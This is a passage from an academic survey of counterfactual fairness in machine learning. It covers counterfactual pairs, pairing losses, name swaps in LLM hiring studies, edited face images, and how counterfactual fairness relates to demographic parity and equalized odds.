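Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theory of race would make a counterfactual about race meaningful. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a position created by history and power, they say one arguably cannot vary it separately from the struggle against injustice that gives the concept its purpose. They reject the remaining theory, that race is a biological trait, as scientifically outdated.

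Their case against the second theory is the weakest step. Laws and institutions create citizenship too, yet we can sensibly ask whether a bank would have lent to an applicant if she had been a citizen. When we ask this, we keep the institutions as they are and change one person's position within them.

Race is harder because it affects a person from birth. If an applicant had been born into another race, she might have had different parents, a different home and different schools, and it is unclear how much of her would remain. Kasirzadeh and Smart raise the related question of how to decide which imagined world is most similar to the real one. The designer of a structural causal model answers this by choosing which background variables stay fixed. The equations then give a precise counterfactual, but they do not justify that choice.

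Kusner and colleagues reply that researchers can experiment on one aspect of race, such as how others perceive it. For example, a researcher can change only the name on a résumé. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that what people perceive as race still depends on what one takes race to be. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that most interpretations of such experiments repeat the mistake that the two find in causal graphs.

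The experiment is at least a clear test of how an employer responds to a name, but it doesn't show a designer how to remove the effects race has already had. In the admissions example, changing the name on the application leaves the faulty score at 60.

Another reply is to replace race with separate components, such as a person's name, accent, neighbourhood, school and family wealth. A designer could then ask what an applicant would have scored if she had attended a better-funded school. For the faulty test, the designer could more simply ask what she would have scored without the fault. She would have scored 70, and we don't need to imagine her in group 0 to work that out.

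Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection applies only partly to such questions. They deny that the components of a social category keep their meaning when the links between them change throughout society, but they accept that one can imagine changing a feature of one individual. A designer can therefore ask what would happen if one applicant had a different school or accent in society as it is. The designer must still estimate the effect of that change and decide which components are unfair. Components may also strengthen or weaken each other's effects, so correcting for them one at a time may not remove the whole effect of race.

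## Substitutes for the missing counterfactual pairs

Researchers who cannot observe a true counterfactual often approximate one by swapping the name on a résumé, editing a photograph, or paying someone to rewrite a text. They treat the original X and the altered version X̃ as a counterfactual pair. The model learns to ignore whatever differs between the two, so the result depends on how closely the edit matches what a different value of the sensitive attribute A would have changed.

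### How a pair supervises a code

The pairing loss is the average squared distance between the two codes in a pair:

pairing loss = E‖f(X) − f(X̃)‖².

The pairing loss replaces the dependence penalty D(Z, A) in the usual objective, and the label loss stays. The pairing loss compares two versions of one person, whereas dependence penalties compare groups. If it reaches zero, both versions have the same code.

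A simpler option is data augmentation, which adds each X̃ to the training data with the original's label. This shapes the code only through predictions of that label, whereas the pairing loss acts on the codes directly. Suppose a classifier gives an applicant a 95% chance of repaying a loan and her altered version 75%. If she did repay, augmentation pushes both predictions towards 100%, but no term in the loss compares them. Even if the predictions became equal, the codes could still differ, and a classifier later trained on them to predict a different label could use that difference.

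However, an encoder that gives everyone the same code also has a pairing loss of zero. The label loss prevents this collapse but preserves only what helps predict Y. Contrastive methods preserve more by pushing the codes of different people apart.

### What ideal pairs would provide

With true pairs, a designer could separate what A affects from what it does not without drawing a causal graph. The theory comes from von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They divide the factors behind the data into a part C, which is the same in both members of every pair, and a part S, which can differ. One function r produces both inputs:

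X = r(C, S) and X̃ = r(C, S̃).

The encoder minimises

E‖f(X) − f(X̃)‖² − H(f(X)),

where the entropy H rewards codes that spread out, which prevents collapse. They prove that at the minimum f(X) = h(C) for some one-to-one function h. The code then contains exactly the information in C. This recovers C as a block, because h can mix the coordinates of C with each other but not with S.

The proof first shows that a code based only on C can reach the lowest possible loss, with zero distance between paired codes and a perfectly even spread. Any other code that reaches this minimum must also be identical for both members of every pair, so it cannot vary with S. It must also keep different values of C apart to spread evenly.

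The theorem needs several conditions:

- X determines both C and S, and r is smooth in both directions.
- All factors are continuous, with a positive density almost everywhere.
- Each coordinate of S changes in some pairs, and its new values cover a range around the old one.
- The code has as many coordinates as C. In experiments with a larger code, the encoder used the spare coordinates to store some of S.
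- The data are unlimited and training finds the best possible encoder.

C and S may be correlated, and C may cause S. The pairs supply the information that unsupervised methods lack.

The theorem does not cover a binary A, but the admissions example can be worked out by hand. Suppose the encoder receives each applicant's score, group and birth region. The applicant from group 1 who scored 60 is paired with her counterfactual, who is in group 0 and scored 70. If the code must be the same for both members of every such pair, it can depend on score and group only through X + 10A, which is ability. Birth region never changes within a pair, so the code can keep it. True pairs would therefore remove the ten-point fault without removing birth region, which no penalty on dependence between Z and A can do.

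Such a code can still reveal A, because the region predicts the group. Von Kügelgen and colleagues saw the same effect in simulated data. Their codes accounted for at least 98% of the variance in C in every setting. They accounted for 7% of the variance in S when all the factors were independent, but 80% when C influenced S.

### Wrong pairs teach the wrong separation

An encoder cannot distinguish a true counterfactual from a bad edit. The next table shows what it learns from three kinds of pairs in the admissions example, assuming perfect training. Each row gives the altered version of the applicant from group 1 and region 0 who scored 60. Accuracy is for the best prediction of who passes the first year.

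| Altered version | What the code keeps | Accuracy | Counterfactually fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 70, group 0, region 0 (true counterfactual) | Ability and region | 100% | yes |
| Score 70, group 0, region drawn from group 0's mix | Ability | 83% | yes |
| Score 60, group 0, region 0 | Raw score and region | 93% | no |

The second edit also changes the region, which group does not cause, so the encoder learns to drop the region and loses accuracy. The third edit leaves the score at 60, which forces the encoder to give that score the same code in either group. The encoder can then no longer use the group to add back the missing ten points. The best rule based on that code admits everyone who scored at least 70, so it rejects this applicant but would have admitted her as a member of group 0.

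The pairing loss can reach zero in all three cases, so it does not reveal the mistake. Accuracy does not reveal it either, since the unfair code predicts better than the one that lost information about the region.

Edits to tabular data often change too little, because flipping one column is easy. Dong and Quan (2026), in *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness*, require equal predictions for two insurance customers who differ only in the sensitive attribute. They present this as counterfactual fairness without explicit causal assumptions. But the requirement leaves out the sensitive attribute's effects on the other features, as did Xu and colleagues' test, which flipped only the recorded attributes. It matches the usual definition in general only if the attribute has no such effects, which is a strong causal assumption.

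### Swapped words

Swapping words is the easiest way to make pairs from text. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, studied a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" as 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" as 2% likely. They trained small neural networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and compared three remedies. Blindness replaces every identity term with the same placeholder. Augmentation adds comments with swapped terms to the training data. The third remedy, their version of the pairing loss, penalises the absolute difference between the classifier's raw scores for a comment and its swapped version, rather than the distance between their codes.

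The table shows the average change in predicted toxicity after a swap, for short non-toxic comments from another forum. Training used 35 identity terms, and the last column covers terms left out of training.

| Method | Training terms | Held-out terms |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Pairing loss, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
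| Pairing loss, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

Pairing almost eliminated the gap for the training terms, while augmentation barely reduced it. On a set of artificial non-toxic sentences, augmentation increased the gap from 0.180 to 0.226. None of the remedies helped much with new terms, so the networks had mostly learned to ignore the training terms. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

Some pairs should not receive the same prediction. For example, swapping the identity term in the insult "That's so gay" gives "That's so straight", which is not an insult. The network with the strongest pairing loss missed 83 toxic comments that the original network had caught, and an author judged that 27 of them had a swapped version that deserved a different rating. Garg and colleagues tried to avoid this by pairing only non-toxic comments, but the network still gave toxic comments and their swapped versions nearly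 equal ratings. It had learned similar internal vectors for all the identity terms, which affected every comment that contained one.

A language model can help find such pairs. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) gives examples of stereotypical sentences that become less likely under such a model when the group changes. A designer could leave out pairs with a large drop in likelihood.

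Swapping words in the training data can still weaken an association in a language model. *Rewriting History* (2025) swapped the gender of pronouns in training documents that mention stereotyped professions, which reduced gender bias at both model sizes tested. The method does not require any two codes to match.

### Rewrites by people and language models

A person can rewrite "Christians go to church" as "Jews go to temple", which replacing single words cannot do. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to rewrite each of 2,299 restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the meal, such as the food or the noise, had been different. The originals and edits total 15,089 texts. Five workers checked each edit, and five rated each text from one to five stars. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) made 19,684 training pairs from these reviews.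 It also tried a cheaper substitute, pairing a review with another person's real review that has the desired combination of aspects.

The rewrites are careful, but they are still guesses about what the same diner would have written. They also leave out indirect effects, because the instructions told workers to keep everything else constant. For example, a terrible lobster might have made the diner less patient with the waiter. The problem is worse for sex or race. Someone who rewrites a woman's résumé as a man's has to decide which schools, jobs and career breaks would have been different, and has no more evidence about this than the designer of a causal model.

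Language models can produce rewrites in bulk, but their wording may carry unintended information about A. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) removed explicit signs of gender from German résumés written by language models and neutralised gendered language. Classifiers based on word frequencies still predicted gender well from résumés by ChatGPT and Gemini, and moderately well from those by Qwen 3. A model that writes a "male version" of a résumé could therefore introduce stereotyped vocabulary or leave traces of the original gender.

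### Edited images and simulators

Image editors can change the apparent sex or race of a face, and researchers have used them to build paired datasets such as CelebA-CF and LFW-CF. The editors learn from photographs in which sex is correlated with hairstyle, makeup and many other features, so an edit to apparent sex may change those features too.

Researchers can measure such errors with a simulator, which lets them change one factor and render the scene again. Von Kügelgen and colleagues built one called Causal3DIdent, which produces images of seven kinds of objects. They trained one encoder on pairs in which the simulator had rotated the object, and another on pairs in which they had rotated the finished image. A linear classifier could identify the object perfectly from the first encoder's codes, but its score fell to 0.33 with the second encoder's codes. The second encoder's codes also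 explained less of the variance in the object's position (0.17, compared with 0.53 for the first), because rotating an image also moves the object in it.

The result for colour was similar. The classifier scored 1.00 when the simulator changed the hues and 0.42 when the researchers distorted the image's colours. In both cases, the image edit looked like the intended change, but the encoder learned something different from it.

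A designer could simulate people and generate as many true counterfactual pairs as needed. But the simulator's equations would determine what the sensitive attribute A affects, so the pairs would be correct only for a society that follows those equations.

### Name swaps in hiring by language models

Karvonen and Marks (2025) make the most direct recent use of name swaps to edit a model's internal representations, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They took 111 real résumés from the IT sector, varied the names to suggest black or white and male or female applicants, and asked language models whom to interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

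With a bare prompt, interview rates for black and white names differed by about two percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap rose to 11 points in Mistral Small 24B, an open model. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured black and female applicants. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name.

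Karvonen and Marks then removed race and gender from the internal activations of four open models, which are the vectors that each layer computes for each piece of text:

1. Run the model on a separate set of artificial decision scenarios that differ in race or gender, and average the activations for each group at each layer.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
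3. Find b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation v to that midpoint: v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u. Do this for both race and gender.

The remaining gaps were usually below one point and always below 2.5 points. The directions came from artificial scenarios but worked on real résumés, which is good evidence that they transfer. Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés without names, adding membership of an alumni network at either a historically black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly white one, such as Emory. The models favoured applicants from the black colleges, and the edit removed most of that preference.

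The table shows the side effects. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the interview rates come from the detailed prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
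| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that correction cannot account for Gemma-3 12B's 13.5-point rise. If two groups of equal size differ by 12 points and both move to a rate between them, the overall rate changes by at most six points. The edit seems to have made that model more lenient towards everyone.

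The study also measured decisions but not leakage. Like linear erasure, the edit works along single directions, so a nonlinear classifier might still recover race from the activations.

In a simple hiring test, newer models did not significantly favour white names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points. Of the 13 other models, nine favoured black names by up to 3.01 points and four had no significant gap. One of those four, GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, also had no significant gender gap. But the prompts gave little context and asked for a one-word answer, and Karvonen and Marks had found that bias can return with richer context.

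A model that makes equal decisions may still represent people unequally. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a direction in three small open models that tracks how expert the user seems. A user's stated demographics shifted activations along this direction, even where the difficulty of the model's answers stayed the same. On the same 111 résumés, pushing Gemma-2 2B's activations along this direction raised the share of applicants hired from 50% to 75%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 25%. The effect of race and gender is less certain, because the caption to the main results reports no significant differences for either.

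### What a name swap leaves out

A name swap changes too little to serve as a counterfactual for race or sex, because the person's schools, jobs and career breaks stay the same. Flipping the column in the admissions example has the same problem.

Those features can reveal the group without a name. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) added languages, hobbies and other activities to anonymised résumés and asked language models to guess the applicant's ethnicity and gender. The models identified ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages alone, with an F1 score of at least 0.97 out of 1. They inferred gender mainly from hobbies and extracurricular activities. After a name swap, such details may contradict the new name, so the résumé describes an unusual applicant instead of a typical member of the other group.

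Removing the race direction with a name-based edit also stopped the models from treating Morehouse as a sign of race. But if an applicant's race affected which colleges she could attend, that effect is still on her résumé, and an employer who values the college's reputation will still act on it.

Names also signal only some attributes, and do so imperfectly. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names for eight combinations of race and gender, and treats these labels as shorthand for what the names signal, not as anyone's true identity. Few names would suggest a disability. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) instead states each candidate's attributes outright, and covers 29 models and 177 occupations. Among otherwise identical candidates, models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than men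 and black candidates 8% more often than white ones. But they selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others, a gap that an audit based on names would have missed.

### Checking generated counterfactuals without the truth

When a model generates the altered version, researchers can at least check that the model behaves consistently. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) turns three properties of counterfactuals into measurements. F(x, a, a′) is the generated version of x when A changes from a to a′.

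- **Composition:** changing nothing should return the original, so F(x, a, a) = x.
- **Reversibility:** changing A and then changing it back should return the original, so F(F(x, a, a′), a′, a) = x. This requires that each input fit only one value of the background variables, which is hard to establish for real data.
- **Effectiveness:** a classifier that predicts A should return a′ for F(x, a, a′).

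The first two measurements are distances between images, and the third is the classifier's accuracy or error. Monteiro and colleagues tested several models on handwritten digits with random colours, where the task was to change the digit and keep the rest:

| Model | Composition error | Reversibility error | New digit recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the image unchanged | 0 | 0 | 10.5% |
| Ignores the image and draws a new one | 19.0 | 19.0 | 97.1% |
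| Conditional VAE | 6.0 | 7.7 | 98.7% |

Two of these models are useless, yet each does very well on part of the test. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) concludes that the checks can identify the best model only if one model wins on all three. Such a win may be rare because the goals conflict. When Monteiro and colleagues edited smiles in CelebA photographs, a model that kept all 42 of its inferred latent variables had a composition error of 3.7 and an effectiveness score of 0.85. Keeping only eight improved the effectiveness score to 0.93 but increased the composition error to 20.9. Some newer methods omit a check. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025), for example, does not report composition because that measure is not well defined for its type of image generator.

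Measured effectiveness also depends on the classifier. Monteiro and colleagues trained one on digits whose colour was correlated with their shape. It was 90.7% accurate on uncorrelated digits, compared with 99.2% for a classifier trained on uncorrelated data. Switching classifiers hardly changed their ranking of the models, but the choice may matter more for faces. If a classifier recognises women partly by their makeup, an editor that adds makeup will score higher, whether or not the edit should have changed the makeup.

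A perfect score on all three checks would not prove that a counterfactual is right, because the three properties hold in every causal model, including wrong ones. The two decoders described earlier fit the test scores equally well but gave the same applicant counterfactual scores of 60 and 80. Both return her real score of 50 if nothing changes and after a change to group 0 and back. No classifier could identify the wrong decoder from the scores. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests stricter versions of composition, such as comparing changes made one at a time with the same changes made together, but a wrong model that is consistent passes those too.

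The checks can also miss an edit that changes too much. Suppose a generator switches an applicant's birth region whenever it switches her group. It passes all three checks because it changes nothing when the group stays the same, restores the region when the group changes back, and produces the correct new group. A tester who recorded the region could see the change, but would recognise it as a mistake only if they knew that group does not cause region.

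## Whether group statistics can replace counterfactual tests

A designer who cannot trust generated counterfactuals can still measure demographic parity and equalized odds, which require only the predictions, groups and labels of real people. If either criterion were equivalent to counterfactual fairness, it could replace tests that use counterfactual pairs. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, come close to claiming this equivalence for demographic parity.

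### The claim that the two are basically the same

Their argument has two parts. They first prove that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity, provided that people's background variables have the same distribution in every group. If Ŷ(1) is the prediction after one sets A to 1, then

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

The first equality is counterfactual fairness, averaged over group 0. The second holds because two groups with the same background would get the same predictions if everyone had A = 1. The third holds because group 1 already has A = 1. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same result for a model of the Berkeley case without hidden common causes. If there are no hidden common causes, a parity gap is evidence against counterfactual fairness.

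The second equality fails when A shares a cause with a feature that the predictor uses. In the admissions example, admitting everyone born in region 1 is counterfactually fair but violates parity. If group 0's applicants had belonged to group 1, 80% of them would still be admitted, while 20% of the applicants actually in group 1 are admitted.

Kusner and colleagues advise counting A's own causes as part of A, which would avoid this counterexample because birth region would then be a descendant. But Silva (2024), a co-author of the paper that introduced counterfactual fairness, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that this was never part of the definition.

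In the other direction, Rosenblatt and Witter prove that a "trivial" modification makes any predictor with demographic parity counterfactually fair. The modification defines a person's background variable as the original predictor's output, and the new predictor returns that variable. Changing the sensitive attribute A does not change the variable, so the prediction stays the same.

This construction changes no decisions, so even the rule that admits able applicants from group 0 and weak ones from group 1 would count as counterfactually fair. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the causal model is already specified. Their theorem applies when the designer may invent the model. Silva objects that a mathematical construct causes nothing, and that background variables should come from knowledge of how the data arose. The objection succeeds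 because a designer cannot choose how the faulty test produces its scores.

### Equal rates with different people behind them

Silva's own counterexample extends the earlier two-coin example to continuous scores. Suppose scores are Gaussian in each group, and a predictor standardises them within the group:

Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A,

where μ_A and σ_A are the group's mean and standard deviation. The predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores that the same person would get in group 0 and in group 1. As with the two coins, no data or experiment can reveal ρ.

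If a university admits everyone who scores above their group's mean, an applicant one standard deviation above hers gets in. Had she belonged to the other group, her standardised score would average ρ, the correlation between an applicant's scores in the two groups, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). She would certainly still get in if ρ is 1, as rank matching assumes, but her chance would be 72% if ρ is 0.5 and 50% if ρ is 0.

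With enough causal knowledge, parity can lead to the right predictor. If the designer knows that the test takes the same number of points from everyone in group 1, that abilities have the same distribution in both groups, and that the predictor is linear in X and A, then parity allows only multiples of X + 10A, plus a constant. Silva argues that this result depends on the assumptions, which nobody can check by comparing rates.

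Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove a stronger negative result. No set of statistical independences puts any limit on how often a prediction would stay the same if A changed. The actual rates do limit it, as their simplest example shows. If r₀ and r₁ are the admission rates of the two groups, and the groups have the same background, then

|r₀ − r₁| ≤ share of decisions that would change ≤ min(r₀ + r₁, 2 − r₀ − r₁).

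When both groups have an admission rate of two-thirds, the share of applicants whose decision would change if their group were different can be anything from zero to two-thirds. The share is zero under a cutoff of 65 on the corrected score, and two-thirds under the rule that favours group 1's weak applicants.

Fawkes and Evans also prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only counterfactually fair functions of the features are those that depend only on non-descendants of A. If A affects every feature, only constant predictions qualify. This result does not rule out the corrected score, because that score also uses the group and because the fault lowers everyone's score by exactly ten points.

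### Data that include only some people

Groups with the same background in the whole population may still differ in the data. Suppose people apply to the university only if they scored at least 60. Everyone in group 0 then applies, but in group 1 only those with an ability of 70 or 80 do. A cutoff of 65 on the corrected score is still counterfactually fair, but it admits 67% of group 0's applicants and all of group 1's. To achieve parity without admitting weaker applicants from group 0, the university would have to reject a third of group 1's applicants, even though they all meet the cutoff.

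Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that most fairness datasets have this problem. Law school data, for example, include only people who went to college and took the entrance test. Models with independent background variables imply that if the men who applied had been born female, they would as a group resemble the women who applied. But some of those men might never have applied if society had discouraged them from studying law.

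The Adult income data contradict such models for sex, assuming sex at birth is random in the general population. Women are about half as likely as men to appear in Adult. Fawkes and colleagues prove that if such a model were right, no woman could have more than about a 48% chance of appearing, whatever her features. But Adult includes every woman in the underlying census data who worked and earned more than 100 dollars a year. A predictor that is fair according to such a model will still satisfy parity on the data, even though the model's counterfactuals are wrong.

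Parity is more useful as a test of the causal model. Kusner and colleagues note that some models imply parity for predictors built from their background variables, so data can be used to show that those models are wrong. Rosenblatt and Witter ran this check on two models of the law school data. The first model subtracts from each score what race and sex predict. The remainders still differed between groups (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the entrance test), so at least one of that model's assumptions is false. The second model, which has a hidden "knowledge" variable, passed (p = 0.95), but many wrong models would pass too.

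### Matching the measure to the cause of the association

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) shows that the right group measure to check depends on why Y and A are associated, so it is not always parity. One of the paper's three measures is calibration, which requires that among people with the same prediction, each label is equally common in every group.

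| Why Y and A are associated | Example | Matching measure |
|---|---|---|
| A affects the recorded label but not the true one | Police record more of one group's crimes | Demographic parity |
| Y and A affect who enters the data | Illness and income both affect who gets a laboratory test | Equalized odds |
| X and A affect who enters the data | Finances and group both affect who chooses a particular bank | Calibration |

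As an example of the second row, suppose half of each group is ill, and a symptom that A does not affect appears in 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people. The data include everyone in group 0 but leave out half of the healthy people in group 1. A predictor that uses only the symptom is counterfactually fair. It predicts illness for 50% of group 0 and 60% of group 1, so parity fails. Equalized odds holds, because the predictor flags 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people in both groups.

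The result needs three assumptions:

- A has no causes in common with X or Y.
- Once one knows A, the only part of X that helps predict Y is the part that A does not affect.
- Two variables are independent only when the causal graph implies it, never because separate effects happen to cancel. This assumption is called faithfulness.

Anthis and Veitch tested their theory on the Adult dataset with an artificial sensitive attribute, introducing each of the three biases in turn. Their counterfactually fair predictor violated the group fairness measure matched to each bias by at most 0.004, and the other two measures by between 0.08 and 0.82. This supports inferring the matching group measure from counterfactual fairness when the designer knows which bias is present.

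Inferring counterfactual fairness from the group measure requires faithfulness, the assumption that causal effects do not cancel exactly. Exact cancellation would be unlikely in nature, but a parity penalty trains the encoder to produce it, so the assumption is hard to defend for a predictor trained to satisfy the measure. The cancellation may be harmless, as in the corrected score, or it may come from favouring different people in each group.

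Group penalties can still reduce counterfactual changes in practice. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, trained BERT to predict from a review whether a product was clothing, and wanted the prediction not to depend on the reviewer's sentiment. The product category influences the text, so under their theory the penalty should compare reviews with the same label. This penalty made predictions less sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives, while a penalty that ignored the label made them more sensitive than using no penalty.

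### Edited photographs of faces

The assumption that A shares no causes with other features is especially doubtful for photographs. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, tested the link between counterfactual and group fairness on images. The study is in the 2024 NeurIPS volume, so its image editor and classifiers are older than the citation date suggests.

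Jung and colleagues started with photographs balanced by sex and label, 720 from CelebA and 632 from LFW, another collection of faces. They used InstructPix2Pix, an image editor that follows written instructions, to make the women look like men and the men look like women. Five people judged each edit using nine physical features, such as facial hair and jawline, as well as makeup. The researchers kept edits with at least three votes, which left 230 pairs for CelebA-CF and 144 for LFW-CF. Five other people found that the edit had changed the apparent sex in 97% and 99% of these pairs. Hair colour and smiling had stayed the same in 96% and 94%.

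The classifiers predicted blond hair on CelebA and smiling on LFW. Jung and colleagues measured how often an edit changed the prediction. They also measured the equalized-odds gap on the original test photographs, again taking the larger of the two differences between the sexes.

On CelebA, the pairing loss reduced the share of predictions that changed in the counterfactual test from 10.26% to 2.53%, but the gap rose from 47.10 to 51.01 percentage points. The rise may be noise, since the gap under ordinary training had a standard deviation of 5.57 across runs. The more reliable finding is that the gap stayed near 50 points after most of the counterfactual changes disappeared.

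### Why hair length can sustain the gap

Jung and colleagues explain this with a third attribute G that is correlated with A but not caused by it. Their example is hair length, since a beard or a jawline does not make anyone's hair shorter. Write X_Y for the parts of the image that show the label and X_G for those that show G. A counterfactually fair classifier can use both. They prove that its gap for a label y and a prediction y′ is at most

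the average, over X_Y given Y = y, of max |P(Ŷ = y′ | X_Y, x_G) − P(Ŷ = y′ | X_Y, x′_G)|,

where the maximum is over all pairs of values x_G and x′_G. In their causal graph, men and women with the same label have the same distribution of X_Y. Their predictions can therefore differ only through G, and by no more than G can change a prediction.

Suppose a classifier wrongly labels as blond 50% of dark-haired people with long hair and 10% of those with short hair. The theorem then bounds the gap between women's and men's error rates at 40 points. If 80% of women and 20% of men have long hair, the actual gap is 24 points, and if hair length were unrelated to sex, it would be zero. The theorem therefore shows that a classifier insensitive to G has a small gap, but a sensitive classifier can have a small gap too.

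To test the explanation, Jung and colleagues edited the hair length in 160 CelebA photographs. The edits changed 15.27% of predictions under ordinary training and 20.37% with the pairing loss. They suggest that a network that can no longer use one easy clue relies more on another. They found the same pattern in a synthetic dataset that used one kind of image noise as A and another as G. As the two became more correlated, the pairing loss kept counterfactual changes rare, but the equalized-odds gap grew.

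Whether hair length is a non-descendant of A depends on how A is defined. Jung and colleagues define A by visible physical traits. If A is instead a person's sex as others treat it, hair length is a descendant, because social expectations make women more likely to grow their hair long. A code meant to exclude everything A caused would then have to exclude hair length, and edits that leave hair length unchanged would be incomplete counterfactuals.

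### Distillation from an ordinary classifier

To reduce both kinds of unfairness, Jung and colleagues propose counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CKD. Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate the outputs or codes of another, the teacher. The teacher here is an ordinarily trained classifier, which relies less on hair length than one trained with the pairing loss. For each photograph X and its edited version X̃, CKD averages the teacher's two codes:

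t = ½(f_T(X) + f_T(X̃)).

It then trains the student f to bring both of its own codes close to t:

½(‖f(X) − t‖² + ‖f(X̃) − t‖²) = ‖½(f(X) + f(X̃)) − t‖² + ¼‖f(X) − f(X̃)‖².

On the right-hand side, the first term keeps the pair's average code at the teacher's value, so the student is less free to switch to hair length. The second term is a pairing loss. As in the symmetric code of Zuo and colleagues, averaging gives both versions of a person the same target. The full objective also includes the label loss and another pairing loss.

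The next table compares CKD with MFD, an earlier distillation method that penalises the maximum mean discrepancy between groups. This version of MFD was also trained on edited photographs. "Changed" is the percentage of predictions that changed after an edit to apparent sex, and "gap" is the equalized-odds gap in percentage points.

| Training | CelebA accuracy | CelebA changed | CelebA gap | LFW accuracy | LFW changed | LFW gap |
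|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.53 | 10.26 | 47.10 | 90.85 | 18.06 | 7.66 |
| Pairing loss | 94.10 | 2.53 | 51.01 | 89.77 | 9.20 | 8.74 |
| MFD with edited photographs | 93.78 | 3.87 | 14.36 | 89.90 | 19.36 | 2.47 |
| CKD | 93.08 | 4.44 | 13.23 | 89.26 | 7.94 | 1.88 |

CKD greatly reduced both problems on both datasets, but its accuracy fell by 2.45 points on CelebA and 1.59 on LFW. Its predictions also changed less often after the hair edits (10.85%). These results depended on the choice of teacher, and CKD's gap on CelebA was 34.49 points when the teacher was trained on the pairing loss. MFD did about as well as CKD on CelebA, so only the LFW results show a clear advantage for CKD over MFD.

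The LFW results also show that a group measure can reveal little about individuals. MFD reduced the gap between groups by about two-thirds, but the share of changed predictions stayed about the same as under ordinary training.

The test sets are too small for fine comparisons. On CelebA-CF, the difference between 2.53% and 4.44% is about four photographs. The filter also rejected 80% of the edited photographs of men and 57% of those of women, so roughly two-thirds of the remaining originals show women. The same editor produced the training pairs, so a network could score well partly by learning to ignore the changes that editor typically makes. On the edited CelebA photographs, CKD had a larger equalized-odds gap than ordinary training (21.86 against 15.92 points), although it was much more accurate. Each edit also treats sex as binary and shows only one plausible face.

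### What the tests detect in a code

A designer can test a code meant to exclude A and its descendants in two ways without a causal model. One is to check whether the code's distribution differs between groups. The other is to flip only the recorded group and check whether the code changes. The next table compares both tests with the true counterfactual for four codes from the admissions example.

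| Code | Differs between groups | Changes when only the recorded group flips | Changes in the true counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | yes | no | yes |
| Birth region | yes | no | no |
| Corrected score | no | yes | no |
| Able applicants from group 0, weak ones from group 1 | no | yes | yes |

The raw score and the birth region get the same results on both computable tests, although A affects the score but not the region. The two codes at the bottom also get the same results as each other, although only one is fair. Running both tests therefore does not replace knowing which features A affects.

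Tests on edited photographs are also ambiguous. When a classifier has a large group gap but its predictions rarely change after an edit, as with the pairing loss on CelebA, it may be using either a harmless correlate of A or a descendant of A that the edit did not change.

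## Testing whether sensitive information is still in the code

To find out whether a code still reveals A, an auditor tries to predict A from it. The standard audit has four steps:

1. Freeze the encoder, so that it can't adapt to the test.
2. Compute the codes of people whose A is known.
3. Train a new predictor of A, often called a probe, on some of these people's codes.
4. Test the probe on the other people and compare its score with guessing.

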